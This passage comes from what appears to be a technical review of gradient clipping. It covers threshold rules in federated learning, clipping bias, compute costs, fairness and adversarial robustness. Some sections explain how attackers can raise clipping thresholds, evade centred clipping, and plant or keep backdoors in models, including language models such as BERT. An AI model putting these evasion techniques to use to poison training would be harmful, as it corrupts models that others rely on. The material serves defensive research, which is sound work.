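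| Median of each entry | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

Without an attacker, plain averaging reached 76.5% accuracy on the different data and 70% on the very different data. Adaptive clipping therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks, and it made the four rules perform almost equally well.

The test was fairly demanding, because in two of the five attacks the hostile workers chose the strength at each step that did the most damage. But every attack aimed to lower overall accuracy, and none planted a backdoor. The clipped gradients also always went into a robust rule, so the results don't show how the clipping would perform with a plain average. The fixed thresholds used for comparison were a factor of ten apart, and a finer search might have found a better one, though an operator couldn't run that search without knowing the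 attack.

### Medians, quantiles and learning rates

FLAME, a defence by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, uses a simpler threshold, the median length of all the updates in a round. The server removes updates that point in unusual directions, then clips the rest at the median, averages them and adds noise in proportion to the threshold. It calculates the median before removing any updates so that filtering errors can't distort it. As long as more than half of the clients are honest, the median lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates.

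Setting the threshold at the median update length is stricter than Adaptive Robust Clipping. With 13 clients, the median is the length of the seventh-longest update, so clipping can shorten six updates instead of four. If three of the clients are hostile, the threshold lies between the lengths of the fourth- and seventh-longest honest updates. FLAME removed backdoors with little loss of accuracy in its developers' tests, but it used filtering and noise as well as clipping.

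The median is a quantile threshold, which sets C so that a chosen share q of updates are shorter than C. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a private version in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*. Each client reports only whether its update was shorter than the current threshold, and the server raises or lowers the threshold until the reported share matches q.

If the threshold is the q quantile of update lengths, attackers can shift it by a predictable amount. When a share p of clients is hostile and sends very long updates, the threshold moves to the q/(1 − p) quantile of the honest lengths. If they send very short ones, it moves to the (q − p)/(1 − p) quantile. With q = 0.5 and 10% of clients hostile, the threshold stays between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the honest lengths. With q = 0.9, the same attackers can push it to the length of the longest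 honest update, and a slightly larger group can push it as high as they like.

SparseFed sets the clipping threshold by multiplying a fixed number L by the current learning rate. In one of its schedules the learning rate peaks at 0.2, so with L = 5 the threshold would rise to 1 and then fall towards zero. Attackers can't influence this threshold because it doesn't depend on anything that clients send, but this also means it can't adjust if honest updates become longer for reasons other than the learning rate, such as an attack.

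Panda and colleagues tested the schedule against colluding attackers with two robust rules, trimmed mean and Bulyan. It lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 81.4% and 81.8% respectively. The paper labels this comparison CIFAR-10, but the figures match its CIFAR-100 results elsewhere. SparseFed itself protects much better, holding the attack's success rate to 4.6% on CIFAR-10, because the server also changes only the parameters with the largest combined updates. That step relies on clipping too, since an attacker who can send an update of any length can make the server pick the parameters they want to change.

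### Clipping around a moving centre

All of these methods measure a gradient's length from zero. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, instead measured its distance from the previous step's result. If v is that result, centred clipping replaces a worker's vector m with

v + (m − v) · min(1, τ/‖m − v‖)

and then averages these vectors. The threshold τ is now the largest distance from v that the server allows. Workers send their momentum, a running average of their own gradients. Because momentum changes slowly, honest vectors can stay near v even when they are long.

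This partly fixes the example in which ordinary clipping fails. Suppose all workers are honest and send the same vector of length 2, with τ = 1 and v starting at zero. The first step returns a vector of length 1. The second step starts from that vector and returns the correct one.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested thresholds of τ = 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and called centred clipping "very stable" across this range, even without momentum. If that held in general, the choice of threshold would hardly matter. But a threshold of 1,000 may be so loose that it rarely clips anything, in which case the stability may be due as much to the attacks they tested as to the defence.

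*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) argues that centred clipping gives "a false sense of security". Existing attacks positioned their updates relative to the current honest average, while the defence measured distance from the previous result, and much of its success came from this mismatch. An attacker who knows the learning rate can estimate the previous result and keep the malicious update close to it. The defence then does not clip the update, because it checks only distance, not direction.

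Their attack makes small changes at right angles to the previous result and keeps them in a consistent direction from one round to the next, so that they add up. The poisoned average also becomes the next round's reference point. The attack lowered test accuracy by up to 33% in image classification, and it also worked against trimmed mean and the geometric median. It relies on the strong assumption that the attacker can predict the honest workers' gradients.

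A separate experiment supports their explanation. They took an older attack that works against trimmed mean and reversed the direction of its changes every other round. Training then converged normally, although each change was as large as before. Momentum, which the defence uses to keep honest vectors close together, also keeps the attacker's changes pointing in a consistent direction. The similarity between malicious changes in consecutive rounds rose from 0.94 without momentum to 0.999 with heavy momentum, where 1 means the same direction.

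Özfatura and colleagues propose making the reference point harder for attackers to predict. The server splits the clients into groups and processes them in turn, so the reference for each group depends on the groups before it. This addresses the weakness without changing τ. A better choice of τ alone wouldn't stop the attack, because an attacker who knows τ can stay within any threshold that leaves room for honest clients.

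### Learning the threshold from corrupted gradients

A fixed threshold can be a very good choice if the operator knows the right number. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, studied a learner that adjusts its parameters after each of T gradients, roughly k of which are corrupted. They measured its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of some fixed parameters u that someone could have chosen with hindsight. The losses are convex, and G is the greatest length of any true gradient. If the learner knows G and clips at C = G, its regret is at most about

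‖u‖ · G · (√T + k)

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. With a million gradients, √T is 1,000, so an attacker can corrupt about 1,000 of them before the corruption costs more than ordinary learning does.

This is consistent with the proof that a fixed threshold can fail, which assumes that some honest gradients are longer than C. Setting C = G rules those out. Zhang and Cutkosky's algorithm also penalises large parameters, because an attacker can reverse a gradient without changing its length, and clipping doesn't prevent that. In their demonstration, reversing 20 of 400 gradients moved a standard learner's parameters exponentially far from the right answer.

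An operator rarely knows G, and a single corrupted gradient can make the longest gradient seen so far useless as a threshold. Zhang and Cutkosky start with a low threshold and double it only after k + 1 gradients have reached it. At most k gradients can be far longer than G, so the attacker can't push the threshold far above G. For example, with k = 10, a starting threshold of 0.01 and true gradients of length 1, it takes seven doublings and 77 gradients for the threshold to pass 1.

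Learning the threshold in this way adds about k(‖u‖² + G²) to the regret, and the researchers don't know whether a better method could avoid this. The learner must also be given k, or at least an upper limit on it, much as Adaptive Robust Clipping must be given f. The method solves the problem of not knowing the scale at the start, but the threshold can only rise, so it can't adjust to honest gradients that shrink during training.

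### How many attackers can move the threshold

The table compares what an attacker needs to push each threshold above the length of every honest update, which would remove the limit altogether.

| Threshold | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Longest gradient seen so far | One gradient |
| 90th percentile of lengths | More than 10% of clients |
| Adaptive Robust Clipping, set for 1 hostile worker in 17 | 2 workers in 17 (12%) |
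| Adaptive Robust Clipping, set for 3 hostile workers in 13 | 5 workers in 13 (38%) |
| Median length (FLAME) | More than half of clients |
| L times the learning rate (SparseFed) | Not possible |

To set the threshold in Adaptive Robust Clipping, an attacker needs k + 1 workers. Since k is never smaller than f, the number of attackers the server allows for, this can happen only if the server has underestimated that number. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the server allowed for one attacker, so a second could have set the threshold, although the robust rule would still have offered some protection. An operator who is unsure how many attackers there are should therefore assume a larger f, although this clips more honest workers.

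Attackers can also send updates with very small norms to lower the threshold, which makes the server clip honest clients' updates more and slows learning. If the threshold is the median norm, attackers need to control about half of the clients to force it up or down. If it is a higher quantile, they need fewer clients to raise it and more to lower it.

These limits have to hold in each round, not just in the population as a whole. Suppose 30% of a large population is hostile and the server picks 11 clients at random. Attackers then have a majority in about 8% of rounds, and in those rounds they can set a median threshold as high as they like. One such round could be enough to replace the model. If 10% of the population is hostile, attackers have a majority about once in 3,400 rounds, and at 1% they practically never do. Hostile majorities also become rarer in each of these cases if the server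 picks more clients per round.

Sorting updates by length also requires the server to know each length, which secure aggregation hides. FLAME includes a cryptographic protocol designed to get round this. SparseFed's threshold doesn't depend on the lengths, although the server still has to check that clients obey it. The quantile method needs only the total number of clients whose updates are below the threshold. A hostile client can lie in its report, but this changes the total by at most one.

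## What clipping costs in accuracy and training speed

Two experiments measured how clipping affects accuracy on CIFAR-100 when there is no attack. Nobile and Grohs raised a network's test accuracy from 58.0% to 64.6% by clipping each example's gradient. When Menon and colleagues clipped batch gradients, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 28.8%.

Both results can be right, because the effect depends largely on how many gradients the threshold shortens. A threshold that shortens only a few very long gradients makes training steadier and can allow a higher learning rate. One that shortens almost every gradient slows training unless the learning rate rises to match, and can also lead the model to a worse solution. DP-SGD also adds noise, which can lower accuracy, and per-example clipping of any kind takes extra computation to measure each example's gradient separately.

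### The longest step that clipping allows

A clipped gradient has length at most C, so one training step moves the parameters by at most ηC. If the best parameters are a distance R from the starting point, training needs at least R/(ηC) steps, as Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich point out in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023). With R = 10, η = 0.1 and C = 1, the minimum is 100 steps. Lowering C to 0.01 raises it to 10,000.

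Raising the learning rate η from 0.1 to 10 brings the minimum back to 100. When the threshold C is below the length of every gradient, step size depends only on the product ηC, so halving C while doubling η leaves every step the same. A researcher who lowers the threshold without retuning the learning rate may therefore measure lower accuracy only because training hasn't finished. The text classifiers of Xu, Wang and colleagues, for instance, needed about three times as many passes through the data at a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

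Raising the learning rate to compensate for clipping stops working once some gradients are shorter than C. Clipping doesn't shorten those gradients, so the higher learning rate makes their steps larger, and steps that used to be safe can overshoot.

If every step uses the exact gradient over the whole dataset, clipping costs only time. Let F be the gap between the loss at the start and the lowest possible loss. For a suitably small learning rate, Koloskova and colleagues proved that the average gradient length over T steps is at most a constant times

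√(F/(ηT)) + F/(ηTC)

The first term is present even without clipping. Clipping adds the second, which shrinks faster than the first as training goes on. If the clipping threshold C is at least as large as the target gradient length, the second term is no bigger than the first. Their experiment with logistic regression was consistent with this. With a target of 0.001, every threshold they tried did fairly well except 0.0001.

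### Why clipping can speed up training

An engineer who uses one fixed learning rate has to set it low enough for the most sharply curved part of the loss that training passes through. There the gradient changes quickly, and a long step overshoots. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, measured this curvature while training a language model and found that it was highest where the gradient was longest. They proposed the condition

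curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁ · ‖gradient‖

where L₀ and L₁ are constants. Most earlier theory assumed a single limit on curvature everywhere.

The function e^θ + e^(−θ) satisfies this condition with L₀ = 2 and L₁ = 1. Its minimum is at θ = 0, where the curvature is 2, but at θ = 10 both the gradient and the curvature are about 22,000. If training starts at θ = 10 without clipping, any learning rate above about 0.0009 sends the first step past −10, where the loss is higher than at the start. A rate of 0.0009 is safe, but near the minimum it takes about 380 steps to halve the remaining distance. With clipping at C = 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.4, θ moves from 10 in steps of 0.4 and reaches 0.4 after 24 steps. Each later step removes about four-fifths of the remaining distance.

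Zhang and colleagues proved a general version. To bring the gradient's length below ε, clipped descent needs at most

20L₀F/ε² + 20 · max(1, L₁²) · F/L₀

steps. The longest gradient along the way, M, does not appear in this limit. With a fixed learning rate and no clipping, the number of steps grows almost in proportion to M on the hardest functions. If L₀ = L₁ = 1, ε = 0.1 and M is a million, unclipped descent can need roughly 840,000 steps per unit of F, whereas clipped descent never needs more than 2,020. Clipping can therefore be faster by any factor if the starting point is bad enough.

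Zhang and colleagues tested clipping on a recurrent language model and on ResNet20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The language model trained fastest and reached its best validation score with clipping. The image classifier also trained fastest with clipping, and its 95.2% test accuracy matched that of SGD with momentum. The image classifier did not show the link between curvature and gradient length in standard training, but did when they combined clipping with a high learning rate. They suggest that clipping lets training cross sharply curved regions that an unclipped run has to avoid.

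Zhang and colleagues got this speed-up by clipping only the batch average, which doesn't protect against poisoning. Their theory for random batches also assumes that every sampled gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true gradient, and a single extreme example can make that distance very large.

### Clipping bias

A random sample of examples gives an estimate of the true gradient. The errors in these estimates normally average out, but clipping may prevent this because it shortens some gradients more than others.

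Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give an example with one parameter, θ, and three data points, at −3, −3 and 9. The loss on a point a is ½(θ − a)², so the best θ is the mean, 1. At θ = 1, the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which sum to zero. Clipping at C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, whose average is 1/3. Training therefore moves away from the best θ and settles at θ = −2.5, where the clipped gradients, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, sum to zero.

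With the points 0, 0, 0 and 4, the same pull towards the majority protected the model because the 4 was poison, but it is an error if the 9 is genuine. Clipping does the same arithmetic in both cases, so we can tell bias from protection against outliers only if we know which data are genuine.

Koloskova and colleagues worked out how large the bias can get. Let σ² be a limit on the average squared distance between the individual gradients and their mean. However long training runs and however small its steps, the true gradient's length may never fall below a constant times

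min(σ, σ²/C)

The proof uses data like a set in which 6.7% of the examples are at −4 and the rest are at 0, which makes σ equal to 1 and the mean −0.27. Clipping at C = 1 moves the solution from the mean to −0.07, so the smaller group loses almost three-quarters of its influence. Doubling a threshold that is already well above σ halves the worst-case bias, but no finite threshold removes the bias for every dataset.

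In an experiment with lopsided random noise, lowering the learning rate brought unclipped training closer to the optimum but did not help clipped training, because clipping introduces a bias that training can't remove.

This bias is smaller with batch clipping, because averaging B gradients before clipping divides σ by √B. With B = 100, the limit is 10 times lower when C is small and 100 times lower when C is large. With per-example clipping, a larger batch reduces the sampling noise but not the bias, according to the bound that Koloskova and colleagues derive for DP-SGD. Per-example clipping, the form that can protect against poisoned examples, therefore has the larger worst-case bias.

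### When the bias disappears

The bias disappears if every gradient at the solution is shorter than the clipping threshold C, since clipping then changes nothing there. Clipping also does no harm when all examples have the same gradient, because it can shorten that gradient but not change its direction.

A more useful case is symmetric noise, where an error of ξ is exactly as likely as −ξ. Suppose the true gradient is (1, 0) and the sampled gradients are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Clipping both at C = 1 gives about (0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.95). The sideways parts cancel, and the average, (0.32, 0), is shorter than the true gradient but points the right way. Writing v for the true gradient, Chen and colleagues proved that with symmetric noise

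average of v · clip(v + ξ) ≥ ‖v‖ · min(‖v‖, ¾C) · P(‖ξ‖ < C/4)

so the average clipped step never points uphill. It can still stall. With two data points at −3 and 3 and C = 1, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere between −2 and 2, and training can stop at any of those values instead of at the best one, 0. The noise there is symmetric, but it is never shorter than C/4, so the probability in the formula is zero.

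To see whether real gradients are symmetric, Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and projected the gradients onto random planes. The distributions looked lopsided before training and became more symmetric with each pass through the data. This may explain why DP-SGD often works with clipping thresholds that shorten most gradients. But the evidence is two-dimensional plots from two small networks, and a group that makes up 1% of the data would barely show in them.

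Chen and colleagues also propose adding random noise to each gradient *before* clipping it. This makes the gradients more symmetric and reduces the bias, but it also makes training less steady. The method would suit an engineer who clips for privacy and trusts the data. A defender should be wary of it, because in the example with the poisoned 4, removing the bias would return the model to the answer the attacker wanted.

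### Six points of accuracy from per-example clipping

Nobile and Grohs trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, for 300 passes through CIFAR-100. They used momentum in all three versions and tuned the learning rate and the threshold.

| Method | Test accuracy | Training time | Validation accuracy after 119 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 57.96% | 119 minutes | 58.90% |
| Batch clipping, C = 15 | 58.84% | 122 minutes | 58.94% |
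| Per-example clipping, C = 45 | 64.64% | 162 minutes | 64.40% |

Per-example clipping took 36% longer than plain SGD, but its accuracy was well ahead of the other two methods when all three trained for the same time. It passed 60% validation accuracy after about 22 minutes, and the other two never reached 59%.

The share of gradients that each method shortened explains much of the results in the table. Batch clipping shortened the gradient on only 0.13% of steps, so it was almost the same as plain SGD. Per-example clipping settled into shortening about 11 of the 64 gradients in each batch, while the average gradient stayed below the threshold. Nobile and Grohs conclude that a few examples had very long gradients and that shortening them made the steps less noisy. The batch average hides such outliers because the other gradients dilute them and partly cancel each other.

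Nobile and Grohs's threshold, which leaves five-sixths of gradients unclipped, is much looser than the very tight ones that removed backdoors from Xu, Wang and colleagues' text classifiers. Nobile and Grohs didn't test any attack, but their threshold might help against poison with very large gradients and do little against other poison.

Their theory raises the threshold within each batch to reduce the bias. If the noise has finite variance, the k-th example gets a threshold proportional to √k, so the threshold for the 64th example is eight times that for the first. Larger batches therefore reach higher thresholds and have less bias. In practice, a constant threshold worked slightly better, with 60.2% validation accuracy after 40 passes, compared with 59.4% for the best rising threshold.

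The gain didn't carry over to GPT-2, a language model, where the extra computing time outweighed the benefit of per-example clipping. Clipping each small piece of a batch added less training time, about 1%, and lowered the final validation loss by 0.006 to 0.009, for example from 3.350 to 3.341.

### A line of constant η·C

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, report another case in which clipping raised accuracy. Zeroth-order training never computes a gradient. It shifts the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction u, and measures how the loss on each example changes:

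aᵢ = (loss on i at θ + λu − loss on i at θ − λu) / 2λ

where λ is the small size of the shift. The step is then −η times the average of the aᵢ, along u. Each aᵢ is a single number, so clipping it to between −C and C costs almost nothing.

They adapted RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to four text-classification tasks and tried many combinations of learning rate η and clipping threshold C. For every finite threshold, the best learning rate was the one for which ηC = 0.0005. The highest average accuracy, 86.4%, came at C = 5. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, thresholds from 5 to 100 with ηC = 0.0005 gave accuracies between 82.6% and 83.0%, compared with 80.9% without clipping. Clipping the average gradient of each batch instead gave at most 81.1%.

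Thresholds of 500 or more behaved like no clipping, even on the same line. With thresholds of 100 or less, training ended at a different solution, which had higher accuracy but also higher loss. The clipped models were overconfident. On SNLI, the average gap between their stated confidence and their actual accuracy was between 0.11 and 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the unclipped model. Accuracy figures don't show this drawback, which affects users who rely on the model's confidence.

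Gollapudi and colleagues also corrupted some of the SNLI labels at random. With 30% of the labels wrong, the model reached 73.7% accuracy with clipping and 68.1% without it. Clipping no longer gave an advantage once half the labels were wrong. When fewer than half were wrong, it acted mostly on the mislabelled examples.

Little of this carries over to ordinary training. Gollapudi and colleagues repeated the SNLI test with true gradients and found no such line. At C = 100, accuracy with per-example clipping stayed above 85% across a 200-fold range of learning rates. The best results were 87.8% without clipping, 88.2% with per-example clipping and 88.6% with batch clipping, from one run per setting. Clipping still limited each step to ηC, but that limit didn't determine the accuracy here.

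The difference probably comes from the random direction u. With hundreds of millions of parameters, u is a very long vector that is barely aligned with the true gradient, so most of each zeroth-order step is noise. Clipping limits that noise and makes much higher learning rates safe. An ordinary gradient doesn't have this source of noise, so clipping helps less.

### The price of noise

Koloskova and colleagues' bound for DP-SGD has separate terms for clipping bias and noise. Raising the clipping threshold C reduces the bias but increases the noise terms, because DP-SGD scales its noise to C. An engineer who needs privacy therefore has to balance bias against noise when choosing C. If the only aim is to limit the effect of poisoned data, the tradeoff is between bias and protection.

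The losses in accuracy and speed can also make each other worse. A tight threshold requires more training steps unless the learning rate rises, and each extra step reveals a little more about the data. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, note that for a fixed privacy budget the noise variance has to grow in proportion to the number of steps, and they derive that the error caused by this noise grows with the square root of that number.

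In tests, noise has often reduced accuracy more than clipping has, as Hong and colleagues found on Purchase-100 and *Amulet* found with a stricter privacy budget. Xu and Chen cite earlier work in which starting from a model pretrained on public data raised the accuracy of private training by 30%, but in their analysis the benefit shrinks as the public data become less like the private data.

### Memory and time for per-example gradients

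Batch clipping needs only the length of one vector that training has already computed, while per-example clipping needs the length of every example's gradient, which ordinary training doesn't compute separately. A naive implementation stores a full gradient for each example, which comes to 64 billion numbers for a batch of 64 and a model with a billion parameters.

Current methods avoid this because clipping requires only the lengths. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, describe the usual procedure:

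1. Run the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients, and use it to find each example's gradient length nᵢ.
2. Multiply each example's loss by min(1, C/nᵢ).
3. Add up the rescaled losses and run the backward pass again.

Multiplying a loss by a number multiplies its gradient by the same number, so the second pass produces exactly the sum of the clipped gradients.

*Ghost clipping* finds the length of each example's gradient without building the gradient itself. In a layer that multiplies its input vector a by a matrix of weights, the gradient for those weights is a table of each entry of a multiplied by each entry of g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The length of that table is ‖a‖ · ‖g‖. Text has one such pair of vectors for each of its T tokens, and ghost clipping must then compare the vectors of every pair of tokens. *Fast gradient clipping*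 instead builds the per-example gradients for one layer at a time, finds their lengths and discards them.

Ullah and colleagues estimate gradient lengths from k random projections instead of computing them exactly. The table applies their memory formulas to one layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, using a batch size of 64 and k = 32.

| Method | Numbers to store, 512 tokens | Numbers to store, 4,096 tokens |
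|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient clipping | 268 million | 268 million |
| Ghost clipping | 34 million | 2,147 million |
| Randomised clipping | 1.1 million | 8.5 million |

Ghost clipping is much better for short texts and much worse for long ones, so some programs choose between the two methods for each layer. Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on long documents. Randomised clipping performed as well as exact clipping, used up to 40% less memory, and halved the computation for the largest layer of this kind.

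The cap is approximate because the lengths are estimated. With k = 32, the typical error in a layer's length is at most about one-eighth, so some gradients exceed C slightly. Ullah and colleagues account for this in their privacy guarantee. The excess should barely weaken the defence against poisoning, because an attacker can't predict the random projections and the errors aren't biased towards poisoned examples.

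These shortcuts don't suit every model. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that they typically rely on calculating a gradient's length for each group of parameters separately and then combining the results. Some language models use the same matrix to read words in and to predict them. The matrix's gradient is the sum of two parts, so its length depends on the angle between them as well as on their lengths.

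### Who bears the loss

Clipping shortens the gradients of rare but genuine examples as well as mislabelled ones, because the model fits both badly and their gradients are therefore often long.

In 2019 Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that DP-SGD lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), they found that under-represented groups produce larger gradients, which clipping shrinks more. Later studies found the effect even with slight imbalances between groups and with loose privacy budgets, and in text and audio as well as images. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) describes a 2022 analysis that identified "inequitable clipping" as a main source of the problem, because it turns the average step towards the majority's direction. In Koloskova and colleagues' example, the group at −4 lost most of its influence in this way.

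Xu and Chen's theory also attributes much of the difference in accuracy between groups to noise. In their simplified two-layer network, the limit on a group's error from noise is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. Within a single class, examples with faint or unusual features do worse than typical ones.

Part of the measured gap may come from poor tuning. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* cites a 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues, who noticed that earlier experiments had reused settings chosen for ordinary training. When they tuned the settings for DP-SGD, the unequal losses did not always appear. Studies that skip this tuning probably overstate the harm.

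Adaptive thresholds fall as typical gradients shrink, and late in training they can clip gradients from minority groups very hard. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a lower bound on the threshold and reports significantly better accuracy on the worst-served class. This is a drawback for a defender, because a bound that protects rare examples late in training also protects rare poisoned ones.

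Gollapudi and colleagues found that the examples clipping affected most often in zeroth-order training included some with wrong labels and others that were genuine but ambiguous. Removing either kind from the data improved accuracy, so clipping hard cases doesn't always lower overall accuracy. But a model trained without the ambiguous examples became overconfident, even when clipping wasn't used. An operator who needs the model to handle unusual cases should measure accuracy on those cases directly.

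### Protection and price side by side

The table shows little relation between the protection clipping gives in an experiment and the accuracy it loses. Changes in clean accuracy are in percentage points, except for Hong and colleagues, who give the relative drop. For Xu, Wang and colleagues, the comparison is with a loose threshold of C = 1. The last two rows cover random label errors with no attacker, and their third column gives test accuracy instead of attack success.

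| Study and task | Defence | Result without → with defence | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, one poison, Purchase-100 | Per-example clipping | 46.6% → 9.3% | Relative drop below 0.1 |
| Hong and colleagues, one poison, CIFAR-10 | Per-example clipping | 50% → 21% | Relative drop of 0.48 |
| Xu, Wang and colleagues, DBPedia, convolutional | Per-example clipping | 95.0% → 0.2% | +0.1 |
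| Xu, Wang and colleagues, IMDb, BERT | Per-example clipping | 90.7% → −0.9% | −3.4 |
| Xu, Wang and colleagues, TREC, convolutional | Per-example clipping | 98.7% → 0.0% | −58.6 |
| Sun and colleagues, handwritten digits | Client-update clipping, threshold 3 | Backdoor worked → stopped | Almost none |
| *Amulet*, 67 poisoned sentences | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 98.9% → 3.6% | −1.6 |
| *Amulet*, 3,367 poisoned sentences | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 100% → 97.3% | −2.0 |
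| Menon and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 40% label flips | Batch clipping | 61.4% → 56.7% | −4.1 |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, SNLI, 30% wrong labels | Per-example clipping, zeroth-order | 68.1% → 73.7% | About +2 |

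## Whether clipping in training helps against adversarial examples at test time

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether clipping during training makes a model harder to fool with adversarial examples. Most of them used DP-SGD, so they tested clipping and noise together.

### Two different gradients

Clipping caps only the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which training uses to update the model while the input is held fixed. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the *input*, which gives the change in pixels that raises the loss fastest.

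In a linear classifier with weights w and score w · x, both have simple formulas. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With the usual loss, −log p, the lengths are:

parameter gradient: (1 − p) · ‖x‖

input gradient: (1 − p) · ‖w‖

Clipping limits how much w can change in one step, but not how large it can become over many steps. If w starts at zero, its length can reach ηCT after T steps, which is 1,000 for η = 0.1, C = 1 and 10,000 steps. Xu and Chen found the same accumulation in their theory of two-layer networks. Their upper bound on the extra loss from an attack has one term that grows with T × C and another, due to noise, that grows with √T.

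Limiting the length of w wouldn't be enough either. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that multiplying a linear classifier's weights by a positive constant changes neither its boundary nor its vulnerability, which depend on the direction of w. Suppose each input has 101 features, the first equal to y and the other hundred equal to 0.1y. All the parameter gradients lie along the same line, so training from zero gives weights proportional to (1, 0.1, …, 0.1) at any clipping threshold. If the weights are scaled so that the first is 1, every input has a score of 2y. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can shift the score by 0.2 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 2.2, which is enough to flip every prediction. A classifier that used only the first feature would withstand any change smaller than 1.

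Real gradients point in many directions, so clipping some more than others can change the direction of w, which may make the model more or less robust. The training rule does seem to affect robustness. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) compared networks trained with SGD and with two adaptive optimisers, Adam and RMSProp. The SGD networks had smaller upper bounds on their sensitivity to the input, and networks with smaller upper bounds tended to be more robust.

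Engineers can also limit the input gradient directly. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) penalizes it during training, which improves robustness but somewhat reduces accuracy. Granziol's defence against poisoning uses a similar penalty. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) builds networks whose layers have limited sensitivity to their inputs. If the inputs are bounded, this also limits the parameter gradients, so differentially private training doesn't need to clip them.

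### Private models that were easier to fool

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with ordinary SGD and with DP-SGD (clipping threshold C = 1, noise multiplier σ = 1.3). They attacked both models with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the sign of the input gradient and keeps each pixel within a set distance of its original value. The table gives accuracy after 40 steps, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

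| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary SGD | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.14% | 96.53% |
| 0.1 | 80.44% | 60.89% |
| 0.2 | 10.15% | 4.36% |
| 0.3 | 1.00% | 0.23% |

The private model was 2.6 points less accurate than the non-private model before any attack and almost 20 points less accurate under the weakest attack. Its decision boundary was also about 16% closer to the test images on average. It was less accurate on images with ordinary damage too, scoring 27.0% on foggy digits compared with the non-private model's 91.6%. On CIFAR-10, the private model was 11 points less accurate before any attack, so Tursynbek and colleagues compared only the shape of the boundaries. The private model's boundary was again closer to the images, by about 11%.

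They tried to separate clipping from noise by lowering the clipping threshold C while keeping the absolute amount of noise fixed, and the models became less robust. But this doesn't isolate clipping, because halving C also halves the size of the clipped gradients, which doubles the noise relative to them.

### Gradient masking

Tursynbek and colleagues saw the opposite effect with high clipping thresholds (C). Against strong attacks that take a single step along the input gradient, accuracy levelled off above zero, at a value that rose with C. They suggested that a large amount of noise might help training find a more robust solution.

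*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) gives a less encouraging explanation. In gradient masking, a model's input gradients become useless to an attacker, although small changes to the input can still fool the model. For example, if we multiply the weights of the linear classifier above (1, 0.1, …, 0.1) by 100, the score rises from 2 to 200 and 1 − p falls from 0.12 to about e^(−200), which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD on the loss then has no direction to follow, but changing each feature by 0.2 still flips the prediction. An attacker could find that change by following the gradient of the score instead.

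Boenisch and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST, one based on LeNet (an early digit classifier) and one with a custom design. On the custom network with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD's success stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. They then used the boundary attack, which relies on the model's decisions and needs no gradients. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original. With this attack, the apparently robust models were the easiest of all to fool. A larger share of their gradients was zero than in the ordinary model, and the rest were much larger.

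Some of their models used clipping without noise, so this is the most direct evidence on clipping itself. The table gives the boundary attack's success rate on 1,000 images when the altered image must stay within a distance of 1 or 2 from the original. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and the last column gives the distance it needed to succeed every time.

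| Network | Training | Success within 1 | Success within 2 | Distance for 100% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Ordinary SGD | 27.5% | 79.4% | 1.21 |
| LeNet | Clipping only, C = 1 | 38.0% | 71.3% | 1.11 |
| LeNet | Clipping only, C = 10 | 41.2% | 77.9% | 1.12 |
| LeNet | C = 10, σ = 3 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 0.15 |
| Custom | Ordinary SGD | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| Custom | Clipping only, C = 1 | 19.5% | 65.2% | 1.41 |
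| Custom | Clipping only, C = 10 | 17.0% | 71.7% | 1.38 |
| Custom | C = 10, σ = 3 | 93.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 |

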